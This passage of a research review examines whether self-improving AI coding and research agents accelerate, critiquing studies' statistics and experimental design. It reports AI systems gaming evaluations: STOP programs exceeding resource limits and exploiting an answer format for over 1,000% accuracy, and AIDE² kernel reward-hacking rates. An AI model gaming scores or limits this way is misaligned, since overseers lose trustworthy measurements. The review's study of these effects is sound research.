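Many of the changes were sensible engineering, such as letting the agent view part of a file, replace an exact piece of text instead of the whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

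Some of the gains carried over to other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the harness evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, adding only about one point with either Claude model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

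All these scores are now old. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* gives results from November 2026 for a simple harness with Claude Opus 5.5. The task samples differ, so the comparison is rough:

| Benchmark | 2025, before evolution | 2025, after | 2026, before evolution | 2026, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 72.0% | 78.0% |

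The 2026 agent did better before any evolution than the 2025 agents did after evolving. Most of that difference probably comes from better base models, which the searches didn't produce.

### What a fixed improver shows

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search, each with one part changed. In the fixed-improver version, the original agent wrote every patch, but parents still came from the growing archive, so improvements could accumulate. Another version dropped the archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always edited the highest-scoring agent.

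| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The full system beat the version with a fixed improver by about 10 points on both benchmarks. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver. This is decent evidence that letting improved agents do the editing helped.

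But the runs used unequal resources, about $22,000 for the full system on SWE-bench and about $10,000 for the fixed improver. Part of the extra cost follows from the system's success, because child agents that work go on to more tests and better agents often cost more to run. Still, nobody knows how the fixed improver would have done with another $12,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These runs make it less likely that luck explains the whole gap on Polyglot, but they are little evidence about SWE-bench.

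Beating a fixed improver is also different from accelerating. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench and the fixed improver gained 19. Suppose those gains had come in this order:

| Improver | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–40 | Rounds 41–60 | Rounds 61–80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Fixed | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 19 |

This example uses real totals but an invented split between periods. The editable improver's lead grows in every period after the first, while its own gains keep shrinking. A better editing tool could produce this pattern by making every later patch more reliable. That would speed up the search once, but gains would then shrink again as improvements became harder to find.

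The comparison also does not isolate the improver's skill. After a few rounds the two searches are editing different agents, so the final gap reflects both better editing and better starting points. Chen and colleagues therefore treat ablations like this as tests of whether adaptation is useful, which is a weaker claim than saying the improver got better.

In the version without an archive, agents edited themselves, but only 32.5% of their children could still edit code, the same share as with the fixed improver, and the Polyglot score didn't rise. When an agent damages its own ability to edit, the damage carries over to the next edit. An archive lets the search go back to an earlier agent.

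### Does skill at tasks bring skill at improving?

Zhang and colleagues openly assume that an agent that does better on coding benchmarks will also be better at improving itself. The hope of self-reinforcing gains in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this assumption. It is a reasonable one, because to change its own harness an agent has to find the right file, understand how the parts fit together and make the change without breaking anything, and SWE-bench requires the same skills. An editing tool that helps with one should help with the other.

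A benchmark task comes with a description of the problem and tests that show whether a patch works, but an agent improving itself has to work out which weakness matters and what change would fix it on tasks it hasn't seen. The effect on later generations may take many rounds to appear. A patch might also raise the score while leaving the code so tangled that the next patch is harder to write. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnosed the weaknesses, so the agents' improvement affected only how well they edited the code. And in the Polyglot runs, the agents used o3-mini for the benchmark tasks and Claude for the editing, so their scores didn't measure the combination of agent code and model that did the editing.

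The version that always edited the best scorer finished about 10 points behind on SWE-bench, which is another reason for doubt. It should have won if the top scorer were reliably the best parent.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied this problem directly. They judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

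CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

Here U is an agent's true success rate, a′ ranges over every agent in a's clade when the budget runs out, and E is the average over the ways the search might go. An agent with a mediocre score can have a high CMP if good agents are likely to descend from it.

No search can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the share of all tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose a starting agent R has children A and B, each of which has two children, and every agent has taken 10 tests:

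| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Clade's tests passed | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | none | 5 of 10 | 38 of 70 | 54% |
| A | R | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| B | R | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| B2 | B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

A outscores B, but both of A's children score lower than A, and both of B's children score higher than B. With the formula above, the Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A as a parent 2.7 times as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose B over A. Both methods would choose B2 most often, so they differ mainly in how often they choose the older agents.

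The estimate is an average, while CMP concerns the best agent. To bring the estimate closer to CMP, the search gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so good descendants count for more in the average. If B2 took 20 more tests and passed 16, the estimate for B would rise from 60% to 68%.

The search also allows for luck. To choose a parent, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and takes the highest. The draws vary widely for clades with few tests, so those clades can still be chosen. The search runs one test at a time and adds a new agent only when the number of tests raised to the power 0.6 is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

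Wang and colleagues prove that a search with the true CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that the machine's proofs use no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount. The assumption about proofs removes much of what made the original Gödel machine impractical. The theorem is a reason to try estimating CMP, but it doesn't show that the real search is close to optimal.

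### How well scores predict descendants

After each search finished, Wang and colleagues compared the number it had used to judge each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. They did this for their own system, for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and for SICA, an earlier self-editing agent that always edits its best version so far. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect linear prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests.

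| Search | Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's results | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do. Squaring the correlations shows that it accounted for between 7% and 20% of the variation in the best descendant's score. The clade's results were a better predictor in every column. Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade's results, so that the score being predicted was not part of the predictor.

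The advantage is less certain than it looks from the weighted figures. On SWE-bench, the unweighted correlation is 0.512 for the clade's results and 0.444 for SICA's scores. Each search also built its own tree, so the predictors were tested on different agents.

Test noise could also explain part of the weak correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score. A score from 10 tasks has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the agent solves half of them. If chance produced half the variation in both sets of scores, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. A clade estimate pools many more tests, so it may predict better partly because it uses more data.

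CMP also reflects more than an agent's skill at making improvements. In these searches, an agent edits a copy of itself, so its children inherit both its code and its edits. A clade can do well because its founder wrote good patches or because the founder's code was a good base for any agent's patches. The correlations show that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent to develop next, but they don't show how much of the difference between agents comes from editing skill.

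### Does choosing better parents help?

In the main comparison, each search was limited to 800 task tests. The SWE-bench scores come from a sample of 60 tasks, and CPU-hours are the processor time that Wang and colleagues allocated.

| Search | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
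| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine had the best scores, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench was two tasks out of 60. It had a larger advantage in computing, using 2.4 times less on SWE-bench and 6.9 times less on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues attribute this saving to running tests and edits in parallel without waiting for a whole round to finish, an improvement that people designed.

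A longer run gives better evidence that the gains are real. With 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the evolved agent scored 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%. SWE-agent, a human-designed harness, scored 39.6% with the same base model.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* tested how much the scores contribute at all. Its system, ELITE, makes seven different changes to separate copies of the same parent. A model then reads all seven programs and writes one child that combines the parts that fit together. Automatic checks confirm that the child runs, but no child attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. These are averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley searches used the SWE-bench Pro tasks for selection:

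| Search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

With about 800 task tests per run, the other two searches gained a lead of one to three points on SWE-bench Pro but hardly improved on the other benchmarks. Their gains transferred much less well than those Zhang and colleagues found in 2025. Overfitting to the Pro tasks is one possible reason. But ELITE also gained far more on Pro than elsewhere without having seen the tasks, so the starting harness may have had a weakness that mattered mostly on Pro.

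ELITE's result suggests that much of the progress in these searches comes from the base model's ability to read a harness and find its flaws. Some filtering is still necessary, because without the automatic checks the average Pro score was 59.4%, slightly below the starting score. Another variant, which tested the seven children and kept the best scorer, reached 91.7% on Pro in a single run but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks.

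### Learning from other branches

A search can also get better patches by giving its agents more information. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent sees only its own history, so agents in one branch can't use a helpful tool found in another unless they reinvent it. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets two parents share their patches, task logs and test results before each one produces a child.

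With 60 agents in each search, sharing raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that had driven the improvements. The best agent had eight of them in the sharing search and five in the other. The four tools missing from the second agent had all appeared in other branches of its search.

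Weng and colleagues deliberately put bugs into agents' harnesses. Agents that could learn from a related agent with a working harness repaired the bugs in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for agents working alone. What an agent can achieve as an improver therefore depends on the evidence available to it as well as its skill.

Weng and colleagues also report that the sharing search improved faster in its middle and late stages. The late speed-up can't be credited to self-reinforcing evolution alone, because they replaced the base model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench runs and halfway through the Polyglot runs. Both searches got the same upgrade, so the comparison between them is still fair.

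Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but changed what an agent sees before it edits its code. Sometimes the agent sees one failed task, as before. Other times it compares its own attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring fault, or compares its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another branch. If the other agent succeeded, the difference points to what the first agent is missing.

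With 200 tests and 24 edits per search, the new version raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its base model, the evolved harness solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further gains.

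The extra evidence seems to help, but how much is uncertain. A search that compared an agent's own attempts but not different branches scored 74.6% on Polyglot, while a search with neither kind of comparison scored 77.9%. Unless comparing an agent's own attempts does harm by itself, differences of a few points between single runs are probably noise.

### Coding and diagnosis

Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that diagnosis is the hard part of self-improvement, and that a model that writes code well may still be poor at diagnosis. They repeated their SWE-bench search with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger than Qwen3.6 and specialises in coding but does worse on tests of general reasoning. The evolved agent reached only 41.7%, compared with 78.3% for the agent based on Qwen3.6.

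This experiment supports their argument less than it seems to. The coding model started at 33.3% and the other model at 68.3%, so the coding model was also much worse at the tasks. Its agent gained 8.4 points and the other gained 10.0, or about five and six tasks out of 60. Relative to its starting score, the coding model's agent improved more, by 25% against 15%. The results fit the view that diagnosis matters most, but they also fit the simpler view that models that do better on tasks are slightly better at improving agents.

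*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) offers more direct evidence that judgement matters. It starts with a search based on *Hyperagents* (2026), in which agents can also edit their procedure for making improvements, and adds a model that predicts how changes will turn out. Each run produced 40 descendants. In the median run, the descendants' average success rate on ten preliminary tasks rose from 17.0% to 29.5%, and the share that did well enough for full testing rose from 5% to 45%.

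The search did better when the predictor kept learning during the run than when it stayed frozen. But like the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver, this comparison isn't a swap test, because the two searches end up improving different agents.

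## Whether improved agents are better at producing improvements

An experiment can distinguish a better improver from a better starting point only if it gives both improvers the same thing to improve. An early attempt at this with language models used short programs instead of whole agents.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a simple improver in Python. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is a program too, so it can also work on its own code:

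Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here I is the improver, t is the round, and L is the language model, which never changes. An improver's score û is the average score of the programs it produces when working on an ordinary task.

The ordinary task was a puzzle about 10-bit strings. Each string had a label showing whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd or even number of ones, but some labels were wrong. A program had to work out the rule from examples and then label new strings. Every improver began with the same basic program for this puzzle, so differences in the results came from the improver or from chance.

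Average accuracy on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more, even though the original improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%).

GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed improving a program by randomly replacing bits of text, with a small chance of a change on each line. This mistake helps explain the decline, because short programs often survive such changes but longer ones rarely do. The strategy can therefore look harmless on the task and still break the improver. If each line has a 2% chance of breaking, a 10-line program survives 82% of the time and a 60-line improver only 30%.

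GPT-4 proposed more useful strategies, such as keeping several good versions instead of one, or running a genetic algorithm in which the model itself writes the mutations. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five new tasks without changing it further:

| Task | Starting program | Original improver | Evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
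| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| A string puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The evolved improver did better on all five, which is good evidence that it had become better at improving programs. But self-reinforcement requires it to be better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that getting better at improving programs doesn't guarantee this. They give this as one reason individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next.

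They also found that an improver can gain by using more resources. When they didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls and tests, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver kept those programs. Another program returned its answers in an unexpected format and was scored at over 1,000% accuracy. A comparison of improvers therefore needs limits and scores that the improvers can't change.

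### Making the whole improver editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed model diagnosed each agent's weaknesses. The system in *Hyperagents* lets the agents change the diagnosis step too. Each program in its archive contains a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which acts as the improver and can edit any part of the program, including itself. The base model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

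The team evolved these programs both to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 rounds, the median score on new tasks rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. When the original meta agent made every edit, the final scores were only 0.0 for paper review and 0.213 for the robot.

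Some evolved improvers built themselves tools to track their work. One tool compared recent average scores with earlier ones, and another stored notes for later rounds. In one note, the improver wrote that its most accurate paper reviewer rejected too many papers, while a slightly less accurate one was better balanced, and suggested combining them. A later note recorded that a change had overcorrected, so the agent now accepted 94% of papers.

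These tools look useful, but the comparison with a fixed improver has the weakness described in the last section, since the two searches end up editing different agents. The team therefore also measured improvers separately, with a score called imp@k:

imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent)

The improver gets k attempts to produce better task agents. It can build on its earlier attempts but can't change itself. The new agent that scores highest on a separate set of validation tasks is selected, and imp@k is its test score minus the starting agent's. For example, if the starting agent scores 0.30 and the selected agent scores 0.45, imp@k is 0.15.

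The team then tried the improvers on a task that was new to them, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. From each of five earlier runs, the team chose the program whose descendants had improved on it most, giving less credit for gains that took many edits. Since each program contains an improver and a task agent, the team could transfer both, either or neither:

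| Improver | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The rows with the original task agent come close to a swap test, because they share the same starting agent and number of attempts. The evolved improver produced a gain of 0.620 and the original produced none, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. The team also tried agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had adapted to paper review and robotics. Those agents produced no gain on mathematics grading, which suggests that making the whole improver editable mattered.

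However, the original task agent scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers weren't in the required format. If its underlying judgements matched the experts' half the time, fixing the format would account for 0.50 of the 0.620, and better grading for only 0.12. The evolved improvers also came from runs that began with the same kind of failure in paper review, so they may have learned to deal with this problem.

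An improver that fixes a formatting fault within 50 attempts is still better than one that doesn't. But the original improver was deliberately simple, and a large advantage over it doesn't show that the evolved improvers could keep finding harder improvements.

A longer experiment supports this more cautious reading. The team ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with the improver free to change itself. Runs that began with evolved programs reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original program, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evolved programs also came from runs that had already spent up to 100 rounds on other tasks, so their total budget was larger.

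The final scores don't rule out a lasting difference between the improvers, because both groups may have been approaching a limit. A human-built grader for this benchmark scored 0.670. Starting from that grader, an evolved improver raised the score to 0.700 over 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller than 0.620, probably in part because the starting agent already worked.

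*Hyperagents* describes self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation that its results do not yet establish.

### Practice at improving

Most of these searches evaluate agents on ordinary tasks, in the hope that agents that perform well will also be good at improving agents. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) instead has agents learn from records of earlier attempts to improve agents. The records contain the reasoning, the edits and the results of any checks. The agents never see a benchmark score during the search.

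Each search runs two lineages for ten generations. In every generation, each lineage's current agent reads the latest records from both and edits a copy of itself, which becomes the next agent. Yang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the original agent made every edit, and with one in which improved agents made the edits but couldn't read the records. They tested the two final agents from each search on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are the tasks solved out of 240 attempts:

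| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek-V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 180 | 196 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 179 | 201 |
| No records | 178 | 201 |
| Full system | 183 | 208 |

The full system solved 4 more tasks than the fixed improver with the GPT models and 7 more with the DeepSeek models. Yang and colleagues always tested the last agent in each lineage, so this comparison, unlike most of its kind, isn't distorted by picking agents that got lucky. But the differences are small, and each comes from a single search. Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

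Even a reliable advantage over a fixed improver would show only that revising the improver helped, not which piece of acquired knowledge was responsible, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains.

The edits in one search show how skill at improving can grow separately from skill at tasks. In the sixth generation, a GPT agent built a tool for reading the records. In the next generation, it used this tool to find and copy a text-search feature from the other lineage, which copied the reading tool. Later agents added limits and filters to the reading tool. The final agents never used it on any of the study's 269 benchmark tasks, so a benchmark score would not reflect its contribution to later edits.

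The MetaRSI-v1 comparison of improvers with and without updates is closer to a swap test because both worked on the same system. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the runs with updated improvers gained about 50% more per round and reached a total gain of 20 points 1.5 rounds sooner. They also carried 68% of their changes to the improvement policies into the next round, compared with 38% for the runs without updates. The updates made each step larger but didn't change where the improver looked for improvements. This is probably the clearest positive result so far, but the direct comparison comes from one starting system and one budget.

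### Evolving a research agent

The tasks in AIDE² are closer to the work of an improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a program to raise a score it can see. It stops when it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers its language-model calls and the cost of running its programs, and then chooses one program to submit.

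In the outer loop, an improver edits the research agent and tests each new version on three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, finding good approximate solutions to programming problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents. The submitted programs run on hidden data, and their average score is the research agent's grade. The outer loop keeps a new version only if its grade is the best so far, and the next edit starts from the best version.

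Hiding the data makes it harder for an agent to win by exploiting the visible score. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade beat the current best on the visible score but not on the hidden one. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from winning just by spending more.

Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, which develops research agents. They compared the evolved agents with one the company had built over two years. That human-built agent also served as the improver throughout the main run. The evolving agent started as a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier agent.

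The main run lasted eight days. The improver made 99 proposals, and the loop accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent.

The original research agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all of its attempts descended from one early draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have done well. Every five steps, it also applies a different strategy to the best program so far. When progress stalls, it can therefore try another approach without losing what it has found.

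The final agent also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the original agent's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for new attempts. If at least 15% of its programs crash, it adds recent error messages to its prompts.

Not every change helped. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed the agent's choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. This repair could have raised the agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

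### Results on new tasks

Four benchmarks that played no part in the search avoid that problem. All the agents had the same limits on each benchmark, and higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
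| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four tasks. It clearly beat the human-built agent on programming contests, but its leads on the two machine-learning benchmarks are within the margin of error. The weather result is striking because the search had included nothing like it, though it is only one task. In each of three attempts, both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting program, while the original and human-built agents found a comparable one at most once.

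Most of the gains came by step 47. The two later rewrites added 77 points on programming contests, nearly three standard errors, but did not clearly improve results on the other benchmarks.

The new harness also helped other base models. Given $20 per attempt at a programming contest, it scored 1,858 with Gemini 3 Flash, the model used in the search. The original harness scored 1,796 with Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model. On the machine-learning contests, though, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

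Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether evolution had made the agents more likely to cheat. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. They timed each kernel on its own, then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it looked faster on its own but crashed in the training program or lost more than half of its speed-up there.

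The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the number of cases fell from 21 to 12, three fewer than for the human-built agent. The search never directly rewarded less reward hacking. The hidden data may have favoured programs that worked outside the visible test, but Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible. The drop makes it less likely that the agents' higher grades came from learning to exploit tests.

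### How many improvements chance would produce

Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven accepted rewrites as evidence of a sustained trend. For comparison, by a simple calculation that is not theirs, 100 independent draws from the same pool, as in the random-guessing example at the start of the report, replace the best so far about 4.2 times on average, or set 5.2 records if the first draw counts.

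AIDE² set 8 records in the main run, counting its starting agent. Srikanth and colleagues made two more runs, in which the loop accepted two and four rewrites, giving 3 and 5 records by the same count. They describe both as complete runs of the same protocol, so each probably had 100 agents too. The three runs averaged 5.3 records, almost exactly the number expected from independent draws.

Eight records in one run isn't very surprising either. With independent draws, a single run would set at least that many about 11% of the time, and at least one of three runs would do so about 30% of the time. The number of accepted rewrites therefore can't show that AIDE² was building on its earlier gains.

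The comparison is only rough. Proposals that crashed received no grade, so each run had fewer than 100 chances to set a record, but this hardly changes the expected number, which would be 5.0 with 80 graded agents. More importantly, a count of records doesn't measure the size of the gains, and a search that builds on its best agent could make large gains while setting few records. The calculation also assumes every agent is drawn from the same pool, but AIDE² always edited its current best agent.

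The timing of the records is more informative. If the agents were independent draws, most records would come early, because the best score soon becomes hard to beat. On average, about 1.4 of the 5.2 expected records would come after the first 25 agents. In the main run, 5 of the 8 did, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. This fits a search that keeps building on better agents. But the evidence is weaker than the 1% figure suggests, because the cut-off at 25 was chosen after seeing the results, and the main run had the most records of the three. *CoEvoBench* (2026) uses a better version of this check, comparing the real order of the candidates with many random orders.

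The final agent did better than the original on all four benchmarks of new tasks, which suggests that the accepted agents were real improvements and had not merely scored well by luck. Its code also combines several separate changes to search and memory, as we would expect if gains had accumulated. However, Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which components drive its performance. One very good rewrite might account for most of the gain.

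A direct test would compare the final agent with the best of 99 independent rewrites of the original agent, using new tasks. The rewrites would serve as a random-search baseline like the one described earlier for Atari games.

### The ignition test

The human-built agent made all the proposals behind these results, so they don't show that the evolved agent was a better improver. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by having the agent from step 47 and the human-built agent each improve a copy of the step-47 agent for 50 steps. Each improver did this three times.

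They call this the ignition test, because they expect diminishing returns to turn into accelerating ones only if the discovered agents are better at driving the loop than the agent that discovered them. The test resembles Sunehag's comparison of a successor with its producer. The human-built agent had produced the agent from step 47, and in the test both started from the same point and ran for the same number of steps.

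The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-built one. On average, the evolved improver came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built one took about 40. If that difference in speed were real, it would be the kind of self-reinforcing gain the test is meant to detect. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied too much.

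Chance alone could easily produce a gap like this. Suppose all 50 proposals in a run are equally good on average, so the best one is equally likely to come at any step. If each improver has three such runs, the average positions of their best proposals will differ by 20 steps or more about 9% of the time, even if the improvers are equally good. Srikanth and colleagues measured a slightly different quantity, but this calculation suggests that three runs per improver are weak evidence about speed.

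The final grades don't rule out a useful difference either. If the final grades of identical searches had a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two improvers' averages over three runs each would have a standard error of about 0.008, too large to reliably detect a true advantage of 0.005. For that advantage to be twice the standard error, each improver would need 32 runs. At the speed of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, so the 64 runs would need about 256 days of running time, although many could run in parallel.

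The evolved agent did at least as well as the human-built one on all four new benchmarks, and much better on two, but it wasn't measurably better at improving agents. One explanation is that doing research tasks and improving a research agent require different skills, even though some of the tasks involved improving harnesses. Another is that the agent had become a slightly better improver and three runs weren't enough to show it. A third is that both improvers had reached about the highest grade that this harness and base model could get on these tasks, in which case a test with more room to improve might show a difference between them.

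The human-built agent is also a demanding standard, because it reflects two years of work. The original research agent would have been an easier one. If the original agent and the agent from step 47 each improved the same third agent, comparing the results would show whether evolution had made this lineage better at improving agents, even if it hadn't yet overtaken the people who built the first improver.

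A clear positive result in the ignition test would still cover only one generation, and Liu and colleagues point out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one come sooner.

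## What limits later rounds

Even with a good improver, a loop slows down if it runs out of worthwhile changes or can't identify which changes to keep. Both problems tend to get worse as a search goes on.

### Most of the gain comes first

*CoEvoBench* measures how well one AI can improve another in 24 hours. Five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, act as researchers. Each starts with a crude harness and a small model with 9 billion parameters that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The researcher has four GPUs and $100 to spend on a teacher model, and it can retrain the small model, rewrite the harness or do both. The five task areas are software repair, terminal work, using apps, customer service and tool use. Each researcher did three runs in each area, for a total of 75.

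The researcher can study one set of tasks in detail and gets only scores on a second set. The final result comes from a third set that it never sees. Astra closed more than four fifths of the gap between the starting system and an instruction-trained version of the model with a good harness. Opus 5 closed more than half, and the other three closed less than a third.

In the runs that made progress, the first candidate typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. The first improvement was also the largest in 25 of the 28 improving runs that passed a check for cheating. Later candidates added comparatively little, even though they could draw on earlier results. In runs with at least five candidates, the share of these later candidates that set a new best fell by more than half from the first half of them to the second.

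New bests become rarer over time even in a random search. Suppose eight candidates score 10, 14, 19, 22, 20, 21, 18 and 17, in that order. The first four all set new bests and the last four set none. If we shuffle the same scores many times, the first four places hold 2.1 new bests on average and the last four hold 0.6. The original order therefore has more early new bests and fewer late ones than chance would produce on average.

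*CoEvoBench* ran this test on the real candidates. Only those in the first half set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs. The early candidates probably built on one another, but the later ones showed no sign of benefiting from a better starting system.

The crude starting point explains some of this pattern. The original system scored between 0% and 2.5% in every area, so the first successful repair was likely to produce a large gain. But progress sometimes slowed while there was still room to improve. On terminal work, the best researcher averaged 24.4%, while the instruction-trained system scored 46.5%.

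In *CoEvoBench*, the researchers never change, and each develops a single system instead of a population. *CoEvoBench* therefore tests whether gains accumulate, but not whether they reinforce themselves.

### One improvement can undo another

In one of Astra's runs on the app tasks, training helped until Astra improved the harness. These are the tasks solved out of the same 51:

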